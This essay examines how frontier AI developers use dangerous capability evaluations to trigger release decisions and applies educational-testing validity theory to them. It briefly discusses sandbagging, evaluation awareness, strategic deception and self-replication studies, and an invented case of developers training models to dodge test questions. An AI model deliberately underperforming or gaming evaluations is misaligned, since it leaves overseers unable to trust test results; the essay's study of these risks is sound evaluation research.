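# Judging dangerous capability evaluations by the decisions and incentives their results produce

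## What dangerous capability evaluations are and how their results trigger decisions

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests during development and before release. They use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which protections, and in the extreme case whether to continue developing it. Many of them have set out how they make these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy that links capabilities to safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023.

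Most of the frameworks focus on the same few dangers. Most people who want to attack with biological or chemical weapons now fail because they lack the know-how, which a model could supply. A model could also enable cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws faster and in greater numbers than people can. Automating AI research harms nobody directly, but it could speed up progress so much that the other dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Some companies also test whether a model can manipulate people, copy itself across servers or deceive its developers.

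### What the tests look like

Question sets are the easiest tests to run, because a computer can give and mark them quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's overview of practice, gives two examples: LAB-Bench, which contains practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers knowledge that might interest an attacker. Developers often use such sets to compare models. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer may not need to test it further.

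When a comparison is inconclusive, testers can ask domain experts what usually stops an attacker, then check whether the model removes that obstacle. For example, many experts think beginners fail at biology because they lack laboratory skill, so a test might measure how well a model guides a beginner through a laboratory protocol.

In the most demanding tests, people or models carry out part of an attack using harmless substitutes. In biology, researchers give novices a sequence of laboratory steps, let only some of them use the model, and compare how often each group succeeds. The difference is the model's "uplift". In cybersecurity, testers can build a simulated company network and have the model try to break into it. These trials give better evidence about the real world than question sets do, but they take time and expert labour, and a trial with too few participants cannot distinguish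 a real effect from chance.

Developers' own staff do most of this testing. Outside evaluators and government institutes usually take part by invitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), third parties test a model independently if the company decides that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

### What a score means

The construct is the ability that testers want to measure. In the biological case, it is usually the ability to help an untrained person produce a known agent. Testers can't let a novice try this, so they measure related abilities, such as knowledge of virology or skill at finding the mistake in a protocol. Validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret a score. If a model answers nine in ten virology questions correctly, that is good evidence that it knows virology, but much weaker evidence that a novice using it would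 succeed in a laboratory, where work often fails because people lack hands-on skill.

A low score may also mean that the testers failed to draw the ability out, a task called elicitation. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Its testers had not always let the model reason in steps before answering, or taken several answers and kept the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these omissions had hidden much ability. OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses a request, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in stages). It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may find better methods after release.

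A threshold is the level of capability at which a policy or law requires some action, such as the point at which a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological agent. A cut-off is the test score that testers will treat as evidence that the model has reached the threshold. For example, a company might use the average score of human specialists on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. The threshold does not determine the cut-off, because a model could beat the specialists on the test and be of little use to a novice, or score just below them and be a great help.

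### One result, from task to release

Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new model has reached "High", the lower of the company's two thresholds, for biology. The work begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and with what result. Experts then write tasks for five stages of making a biological weapon: coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, multiplying it, formulating it and releasing it. They also check whether the model can use outside tools, for example to order precursor materials online.

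By this point, OpenAI has already decided which harms and attackers to consider. It counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its High threshold concerns novices and known agents, so a model that helped a trained virologist with a known agent but barely helped a novice would fall below it. Choosing a different attacker would have produced different tasks.

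OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Before each test, it sets a cut-off score, which it calls an "indicative threshold". The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below the cut-offs, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

A score above the cut-off is less conclusive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, explains that some tests can help to rule out a capability, but a pass does not establish that the model has it. This makes sense for a question set, because a model that fails lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but that knowledge is only one of several things an attack requires. The committee can therefore ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, outside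 evaluations, or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. The committee decides whether to ask for them and how much weight to give the results.

OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold as a holistic judgement of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. There is no formula for this, so two committees with the same scores could reasonably disagree. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule that out, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records for a model called Astra.

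If the committee finds that the model has reached High, staff write a second report on safeguards. It lists the ways the harm could still happen, the measures against each, the evidence that the measures work, and the risk that remains. Measures against misuse by outsiders might include refusals that are hard to circumvent, monitoring that catches an attacker in time, or limiting access to trusted users. The committee must then judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard for which OpenAI gives no number. If a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it acknowledges the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

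The committee makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. So people make at least half a dozen choices between the initial score and the release decision, and executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial results make the final choice.

### The three frameworks in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds, but they differ considerably in what must follow when a model reaches one.

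OpenAI's current thresholds date from April 2025:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the whole production cycle through connected equipment with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a bare statement of the goal |
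| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months |

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must tighten security during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. For self-improvement capabilities, the High level requires only the tighter security. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it specifies safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

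In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But it kept using the existing definitions, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed a model at Critical for the first time. Its plans since then give more weight to decisions made before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was sorting its safeguards into those for research, internal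 use and release.

Anthropic has moved away from a strict if-then rule. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. This version has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and automated research.

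For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry column unilaterally. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The columns differ most for automated research, where the company's own plan includes ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and a published risk report that at least one outside party reviews. The industry column lists a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state, or malicious insiders with full access, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

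Anthropic ties its decisions less closely to test results than OpenAI does. It says it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so its policy contains no cut-offs. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

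Anthropic can declare a threshold met without having a model that meets it. One of its tests for automated research is whether the company observes *or expects* a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was based on a forecast, not on a current model's test score.

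Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. To judge this, testers need to estimate how many such attackers exist and how often they would succeed, in addition to examining the model's answers. METR compared this version with other companies' policies in December 2025, and counts Google DeepMind among the companies that prescribe security for model weights (the numbers in a trained model)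 and safeguards on deployment, and that set conditions for halting both deployment and development.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve companies' policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and a commitment to full elicitation in only seven. Only xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most companies rely on judgement, as OpenAI's committee does.

### The legal duties

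Until recently all of this was voluntary. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the systemic risks they find. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories of the code must define tiers for each systemic risk. As METR quotes it, the code requires these tiers to be measurable, to be based on what models can do, and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a signatory always has a further tier to test for.

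California's Senate Bill 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it assesses them. The law lets each developer set its own thresholds, but the developer must comply with the framework it publishes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document, counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This is a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the company's own policy. Yet the framework's upper two tiers for biology match the policy's High and Critical tiers almost word for word. OpenAI has widened the range of harms that count without changing the capability thresholds meant to warn of them.

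### When much depends on the score

A finding that a model has reached a threshold is expensive because it can delay a release, restrict who may buy access, or stop a training run. Constantin reports that even a lesser measure, the monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs, adds roughly 20% to their computing costs. In most cases, the company that would bear the expense also writes the tasks, decides how hard to push the model to perform, sets the cut-off and interprets the result. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the teams that build models and those that assess them, which would help, though both teams would still work for the same company.

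Even without anyone cheating, a tester short of time might try fewer prompts, and a committee might interpret an ambiguous result in the way that lets a launch go ahead. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the capabilities it is studying, because a model that does worse in testing than in use would undermine the evaluation.

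A test can measure well in a laboratory, where nobody gains or loses by the score, but less well once decisions depend on the score. Schools, vehicle regulators and auditors have faced this problem, and their experience gives some idea of how large the effect can be and what reduces it. Measurement theorists have long disagreed about how much of the problem to attribute to the test and how much to the people who use it.

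## Deciding which consequences count against an evaluation

A test result that delays a release costs the developer money, and one that wrongly clears a model can lead to deaths. Neither outcome by itself shows that the test was at fault, because an accurate test can lead to an expensive decision and a committee can misuse an accurate score. A reviewer who judges an evaluation by its consequences therefore needs a rule for deciding which ones count against it. The most influential rule comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, and theorists of educational testing still dispute it.

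### Messick's account of validity

Testers traditionally treated three separate kinds of validity as interchangeable. They could show that a test's tasks covered the subject (content validity), that its scores agreed with an outside standard (criterion validity), or that its scores reflected an underlying ability (construct validity). Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) replaced all three with a single judgement of how far evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of interpretations and actions" that people base on scores.

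Messick's definition of validity covers actions based on test results, so the consequences of those actions matter too. It also ties validity to a particular interpretation or use, so nobody can validate a test once and for all. Messick wrote mainly about pupils and job applicants, but he meant his principles to cover any way of observing consistent behaviour, including simulations and work samples. He also meant them to apply to objects and institutions as well as people, so his account does not exclude AI models.

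On this account, scores go wrong in two ways. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability raises or lowers the scores. For example, a science test that requires a lot of reading gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a sight-reading test gives a musician who has already practiced the piece a score that is too high. Similarly, an AI model's score is too high if the model saw the test questions during training, and too low if an automatic grader can't parse its correct answers.

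Messick expected to find both faults in every assessment, so the useful question is how large they are. He also warned that people will argue over what is irrelevant. Communication skill is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, a model's ability to explain virology clearly is irrelevant if testers want to measure its knowledge, but highly relevant if they want to measure how much it could help a novice.

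Messick divided the overall judgement into six aspects. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to a biological evaluation like OpenAI's, which covers five stages of making a weapon.

| Aspect | What a reviewer checks | In a biological evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks cover the construct, in proportion to what matters | Whether there are tasks for all five stages, or mostly for the stages that are easy to write questions about |
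| Substantive | Whether those tested really use the abilities in question | Whether the model works out what went wrong in a protocol or recalls a published answer |
| Structural | Whether the scoring matches how the abilities combine | Whether an average hides a stage at which the model always fails |
| Generalisability | Whether scores hold across tasks, occasions, settings and markers | Whether the model does as well on fresh questions and with different software around it |
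| External | Whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts | Whether models with higher scores give novices more help in laboratory trials |
| Consequential | What follows from interpreting and using the scores | Which releases the result delayed or allowed, and whether an accurate score would have done the same |

Validation studies easily miss the structural aspect. Messick pointed out that an ordinary total score lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, and that two well-known analyses of his time had paid little attention to this. Such compensation could matter a great deal in a weapons evaluation, because an attacker who can't get past one stage gains little from excellent help with the other four.

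He then arranged the same ideas in a four-cell matrix. The rows are two ways to justify testing, by evidence about what the scores mean or by its consequences, and the columns are two things people do with scores.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and usefulness for the purpose |
| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus the values that the interpretation implies | Everything in the other cells, plus the social consequences of use |

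Suppose a model scores 80% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The top left cell requires evidence that the score reflects skill at troubleshooting. The top right adds evidence that this skill matters to a novice attacker and that the test is worth running. The bottom left covers labels, because a company that calls a result "High" or "Critical" is also telling readers how alarmed to be. The bottom right covers how the result affects the release, the safeguards and the people who wanted to use the model. Construct validity appears in every cell, so a good outcome can't replace evidence about what the score means.

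Messick included potential consequences as well as actual ones, with some trepidation because potential ones are hard to forecast. Testers who try to forecast them learn where to look for side effects and may have time to prevent some.

### When a bad outcome counts

Messick thought a harmful consequence counts against a test's validity only when it comes from a measurement problem, either underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. Harm that follows from an accurate score is a problem of social policy, and people should take it up with whoever decided how to use the score.

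A reviewer can apply the rule by asking whether the outcome would have been the same if the test had measured the ability accurately. If so, even a bad outcome doesn't count against the test.

In schools and hiring, the typical injustice is a score that is too low and holds somebody back. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a score that is too low helps the developer and endangers everybody else, while one that is too high holds the developer back. The rule applies to both errors because it depends on what caused the error, not on whom it harms.

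It also forbids distorting scores for a good purpose. Some employers in the United States had adjusted test scores for minority applicants. Messick held that psychologists should keep such adjustments distinct from valid assessment, because the adjustments changed what the scores meant. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants more caution about AI models should lower the cut-off openly. Adding easy questions until more models reach the old cut-off would have the same effect on releases, but nobody could tell what the score measured.

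### The case for separating meaning from use

Critics accepted that testers should care about consequences but objected to calling this validity. A single issue of the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* carried four papers on the dispute, and Messick replied to some of the arguments in *Test Validity* in 1998. James Popham summarized the critics' position in the title of his paper, "Consequential Validity: Right Concern — Wrong Concept". William Mehrens gave the example of a man with a high reading on the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Whether the reading indicates cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows does him any good, so a botched operation would not make the reading wrong.

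Denny Borsboom and two colleagues offered a much narrower definition of validity in 2004. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They acknowledged that someone who calls a test valid in this sense is not also claiming that it is reliable, predicts well or is free of bias.

Cizek developed the separation most fully in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016). He distinguished what test scores mean from whether people should use them for a given purpose. If a biology exam closely matches the curriculum, that supports reading its scores as measures of biology knowledge, but it doesn't establish that schools should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. If requiring the exam keeps more pupils in school, that is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the exam matches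 the curriculum. Since neither kind of evidence can make up for a lack of the other, Cizek concluded that nobody can combine them into one judgement. He added that nobody ever had, despite decades of official advice to do so.

The danger he identified could arise in an AI company. A cybersecurity evaluation might prompt the company to protect its model weights better, which would be welcome even if the scores had little to do with skill at attacking networks. If "validity" includes good consequences, the company could cite the better security as evidence of validity and leave a poor test unchanged. Messick's matrix rules this out in principle, because it requires construct validity in every cell, but including consequences in the concept of validity makes the mistake easier to make.

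Cizek wanted testers to study consequences more rigorously, but under another name. He proposed that they justify each use of a test with evidence on its consequences (including rates of false positives and false negatives), its costs, the alternatives and its fairness. He also proposed that they borrow methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes work. He complained that the loudest, most powerful or best-funded people too often decide how tests are used. The same complaint could easily be made about an AI developer that writes the test, interprets the score and decides whether to release the model.

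Cizek allowed one exception to the separation. In an experiment described by the psychologist Robert Guion, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line very close to them. The men did worse because their longer arms left them too cramped to move quickly. Their higher failure rate was a consequence of testing, and it revealed that arm length was affecting a measure of packing speed. Cizek thought such cases rare. They are probably more common with AI models, because users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, and each discovery can reveal something the test missed.

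### Shepard, Kane and the testing Standards

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, replied that a test's use affects its meaning from the start, because designers need to know the use before they can write the test. A reading test used to place pupils in classes must be most precise near the cut-off, while one used to compare countries must cover material fair to each country's curriculum. Similarly, an AI test used to rule out a capability needs tasks that a harmless model would fail, whereas one used to rank models needs tasks of every difficulty.

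She also objected to redefining "valid", a word that courts and the public rely on. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which used intelligence tests to select employees for better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had no evidence that they related to job performance. A year later a California court stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Shepard argued that the tests might have been good enough for research on intelligence, but were not valid for deciding whether a child could benefit from an ordinary classroom. People who hear that a test is valid assume it is adequate for its purpose. She called it a "bait-and-switch" to tell them a test is valid while meaning only that the attribute being tested causes some of the variation in scores.

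Shepard objected to Borsboom's definition because scores usually have several causes. If practice on similar questions raises intelligence scores as much as intelligence does, most people would doubt the test, but the definition doesn't account for that doubt. She also called Messick's matrix a mistake, because its rows and columns encouraged readers to separate things he had considered inseparable.

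Shepard limited which consequences count against a test's validity. The price of the test and whether a school can afford the computers to run it don't count, but low scores caused by pupils never having used the computer program do. Similarly, the computing bill for an AI evaluation is a budget matter, but a testing harness that the model can't operate is a validity problem because it makes the scores too low.

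A definition this broad could leave testers with an endless list of things to check. Michael Kane's argument-based approach, which Shepard adopted, makes the work manageable. The tester first writes an interpretive argument that lists every step from the score to the decision, along with the assumptions behind each step. The tester then builds a validity argument by gathering evidence on those assumptions, starting with the most important.

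Kane's example was a test that assigns college students either to calculus or to a remedial algebra course. Using the test this way assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test samples the right algebra, and that the remedial course teaches it. Less obviously, it also assumes that students with high scores would not have done better in calculus if they had taken the remedial course first. If everybody benefits from the course, there is no reason to use the test to decide who takes it.

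A cut-off that triggers safeguards against biological misuse rests on a similar chain of assumptions:

- The tasks sample the skills whose absence now stops novices.
- A low score reflects a lack of ability and not poor elicitation.
- Models above the cut-off give novices substantially more help than models below it.
- The safeguards reduce the harm that such help could do.
- Models below the cut-off would gain little from the same safeguards.

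The last two concern consequences, and the decision depends on them as much as on the first three. Shepard advised testers who can run only one or two studies to use them to test the most important claim rather than to analyze whatever data they already have. For many developers, that would mean comparing how much models above and below the cut-off help real novices, instead of adding another question set.

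The profession's official guidance is closer to Shepard than to Cizek. Three American bodies, for education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME), jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity as how well evidence and theory support what testers take scores to mean for a particular use. It lists five sources of validity evidence, including the consequences of testing. Cizek would keep the other four and move consequences to the justification of use. *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, AERA's briefing on that edition, describes the treatment of validity as largely unchanged. The edition did clarify that consequences help testers evaluate the "theory of action" behind a use, which is the account of how using the test should produce its benefits.

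The three bodies are now revising the *Standards*. NCME (2026) scheduled a session on the foundations of the revision at its April meeting, and the education site Getting Smart, in *A Hint is Not a Diploma*, expected a draft for review in the autumn. Kane had warned that treating test use separately from validity would mean rewriting much of the standard advice to testers, and Cizek replied that astronomers had to rewrite their textbooks after Copernicus.

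### How AI researchers have taken sides

Researchers who evaluate AI have borrowed from this literature selectively. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) include consequences among five forms of validity that any claim about an AI system needs. They count gaming, unfair results and bad policy based on flawed assessments among the risks. Yet they treat consequential validity as a separate form, which Messick had explicitly rejected. They side with two of his critics, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who thought that putting everything under construct validity hides the differences between uses of a test.

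Salaudeen and colleagues also count consequences that Messick's rule would exclude. They ask, for instance, whether an emphasis on olympiad mathematics narrows AI research at the expense of other kinds of reasoning. It might, but even a perfectly accurate mathematics test could have that effect, so the rule would treat it as a matter of policy. Another of their examples would count under the rule. If an employer mistakes a high score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for general reasoning ability and replaces workers with an unsuitable system, the harm comes from reading more into the score than the questions cover.

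Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use the same framework but leave out consequences. They rated 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. For each study they judged construct, content and external validity (whether a finding holds outside the experiment), and they concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They explain in a footnote that they focused on the validity of claims, "not on the societal implications of how evaluations are ...".

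The choice suits Uuk and colleagues' task, because a study's evidence for deception is equally strong whatever a regulator later does with it. Their checklist for external validity still covers faults that lead to bad decisions, including poor elicitation and evaluation awareness, both of which can make a dangerous model look safe. They consider consequences in their policy advice, where they recommend seeking better evidence when it is weak, rather than dismissing the risk, because losing control could be irreversible. They first establish what the studies mean and then decide what to do about it, much as Cizek proposed.

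Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, take a position between the two camps. They discuss AI systems that judge people, and their main example is a hiring model that accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer may treat a low prediction as a sign of laziness and reject the applicant. The model's accuracy doesn't support the charge of laziness or the rejection, and it doesn't show that hiring by its scores would improve the workforce. Mukundan and colleagues therefore want institutions to justify the step from data to claim separately from the step from claim to decision. But they would require institutions to put both justifications in one document, a "Validity Case", and to state there what happens if either fails: a narrower use, more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or another look at decisions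 already made.

Other recent work is similarly divided. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) follows Messick in tying validity to a particular interpretation and use. It treats adding a new decision rule to existing results as a new use that needs its own consequential evidence. On that view, a company that moves its cut-off can't rely on the old validation, even if it changes none of the questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites Messick but checks only whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree where they should and differ where they should. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a framework for judging measures of machine-written text, also starts from Messick but keeps only concurrent and construct validity.

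A definition of validity that leaves out consequences can still expose a serious fault. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses such a definition and cites an analysis that compared 194,955 public benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This comparison was enough to show underrepresentation across a whole field, without any study of consequences.

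### Four invented cases

A developer's evaluation finds that a new model can guide novices through making a known pathogen. Laboratory trials confirm the result, and the company delays the release by four months to build safeguards. It loses revenue, and vaccine researchers go four months without a helpful tool. These harms are real, but they don't count against the evaluation's validity, because a perfect test would have caused them too. An objection to the length of the delay is a criticism of the safety framework.

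Another developer tests a model with 200 biology questions and a cut-off of 70%. 120 of the questions cover harmless textbook facts, such as the classification of bacteria, and 80 cover faults in laboratory work. The model answers 114 of the textbook questions and 42 of the laboratory questions correctly. Its overall score of 78% triggers a delay, although it scored only 52.5% on the laboratory questions. If other evidence confirms that the model can't help a novice, the delay came from construct-irrelevant variance (score differences caused by something the test isn't meant to measure), and it counts against the test. The company loses revenue and the researchers lose time, as in the justified delay, but here an accurate test would have prevented those losses.

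Suppose a cybersecurity evaluation gives a model 40 tasks and lets it reply only in text. The model solves 6, well short of the cut-off of 20, so the company releases it. Outside researchers then give the model a command line and a debugger, and it solves 27. Any attacker would have had the same tools, so the evaluation underestimated the model's ability, and attacks that the release made possible count against the evaluation. Messick described the same fault in tests of people, who score too low when the assessment lacks something that would have let them show their competence.

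The verdict changes if the executives would have released the model even after a score of 27. In that case the test's fault made no difference to the outcome, and the executives are to blame. The verdict also changes if the test included the tools and scored the model accurately, but the company set its cut-off too high. The fault then lies in the claim that models below the cut-off are safe. Salaudeen and colleagues make the general point that a claim based on a cut-off can be invalid even when the underlying property is measured perfectly. A bad cut-off counts against validity because it is part of how the score is interpreted, but a threshold that tolerates too much danger doesn't, because how much danger to tolerate is a policy choice.

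Suppose an industry adopts a test of 300 questions with a cut-off of 60%, and at first the scores are accurate. Models that reach the cut-off need expensive safeguards, so developers have a reason to want low scores. Over two years, without breaking any rules, they remove the tested topics from their training data and train their models to decline questions worded like those in the test. A new model then scores 41%, and its developer releases it without the safeguards. The same model scores 68% on fresh questions about the same skills, so the original test no longer measures those skills accurately.

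Messick's rule clearly covers part of this case. By the end, training aimed at particular questions is changing the scores, which is construct-irrelevant variance, so the release counts against the test as it now stands. But the rule only addresses how a flaw in the test leads to harm, and here the use of the test created the flaw. A reviewer who wants to count the outcome against the original decision to adopt the test must extend the rule to cover invalidity caused by the stakes.

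Messick's text partly supports the extension. He called validity "an evolving property" and validation a continuing process, because what a score means depends on the context as well as on the questions. His example of the well-drilled musician shows that preparation alone can break the link between score and ability. He also wanted testers to anticipate consequences, which would include this one. Shepard went further. Once research has shown that a whole class of tests has a harmful effect, as it has for inflated scores in high-stakes school testing, she would have validators look for that effect in each new test of the class. Researchers who study AI benchmarks have similar concerns. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that names misaligned incentives and gaming among nine systemic problems.

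The extension needs a limit, because developers can also respond to a test as its designers hoped. If they had removed dangerous knowledge thoroughly, the model would also have done badly on the fresh questions, and the fall in scores would have been real. Only the part of the fall that does not show up on a second measure of the same skill counts against the test.

### Where the two views agree

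Cizek would describe these cases differently but act on them in much the same way. He called it "professionally reckless" to use scores whose meaning lacks support, so he would not rely on the trivia-laden biology score, the score measured without tools or the score that developers had lowered through training. That last score is invalid even under Borsboom's narrow definition, to the extent that differences in ability no longer cause the differences in scores. None of these theorists would call the test invalid because it correctly delayed a dangerous model, or treat an accurate score as enough to justify the delay, which also depends on how much harm mistakes in each direction would do and on whether the safeguards work.

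Under both views, somebody must also track what happens after a decision. Messick treats this as part of validation, while Cizek treats it mainly as part of justifying a test's use. But the example of the golf-ball packers shows that it can also reveal a fault in the measurement.

Cizek and Shepard disagree about whether a test is valid when the industry first adopts it if its scores will later lose their meaning. For Cizek, the test is valid because the testers' interpretation of the scores is correct at that point, and the foreseeable pressure on developers matters only in deciding whether to use it. Shepard considers a test invalid for a use if the stakes attached to it will predictably make it stop working. On either view, the industry should not tie expensive safeguards to a fixed set of questions without a plan to check and replace them.

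The other disagreement concerns what a developer may claim. Under the *Standards*, a company that calls its evaluation valid must state the intended use and support it. Under Cizek's scheme, the company could call the scores valid and defend the release decision separately, or not defend it at all if nobody insisted. A reviewer can avoid the dispute by asking for two findings, each with its own evidence. The first might be that the score shows specialist-level skill at fixing laboratory protocols, with the intended use stated. The second might be that a four-month delay is justified because novices lack that skill and the planned safeguards would keep them from getting it from the model.

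## Setting out the decision, the possible errors and their costs

Before testing begins, a company should write down which model it will test, who will make the decision, what the options are, and which results would lead to which option. Otherwise a reviewer who asks whether a four-month delay was justified can't tell what the company would have done if the score had been different. An outsider can later check whether the company kept to a rule such as "If the model scores above 60%, we will release it only with misuse filters", but can't do the same for "We will consider biological risk before release", because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular choice.

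The record should also state what the company will do if it has no test result, or an unclear one. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic required stronger protections for any model that it had not yet found to be far enough below a threshold. A developer that wants to avoid the expense of those protections then has to run a good test, whereas it would do best by testing late or badly if the default were to release the model without them.

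The default also shows whether a test matters to the decision. If no possible result would change what the company does, the company may still learn something from the test, but it can't cite the result as its reason for acting.

### Who pays for a miss and a false alarm

In a miss, the company releases a dangerous model without the safeguards. In a false alarm, it applies the safeguards to a model that doesn't need them.

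The victims of an attack would suffer nearly all the harm from a miss. The developer would be affected only through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. It bears a much larger share of the losses from a false alarm, because it loses sales during a delay and pays for extra computing and security. False alarms also harm legitimate users, for example when a model refuses to answer a vaccine researcher's questions. A company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from misses, so the record should list the losses to everyone affected.

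### When safeguards are worth applying

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, given everything the company knows. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right choice. M is therefore the harm the safeguards would have prevented, minus what they would have cost.

| | Model has the capability | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
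| **Apply the safeguards** | Right choice, no loss | False alarm, loss of F |
| **Release without them** | Miss, loss of M | Right choice, no loss |

If the company applies the safeguards, it loses F only when the model is harmless, so its expected (average) loss is (1 − *p*)F. If it releases the model without them, its expected loss is *p*M. The safeguards are the better choice when

*p*M > (1 − *p*)F

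Adding *p*F to both sides gives *p*(F + M) > F, and therefore

***p* > F / (F + M)**

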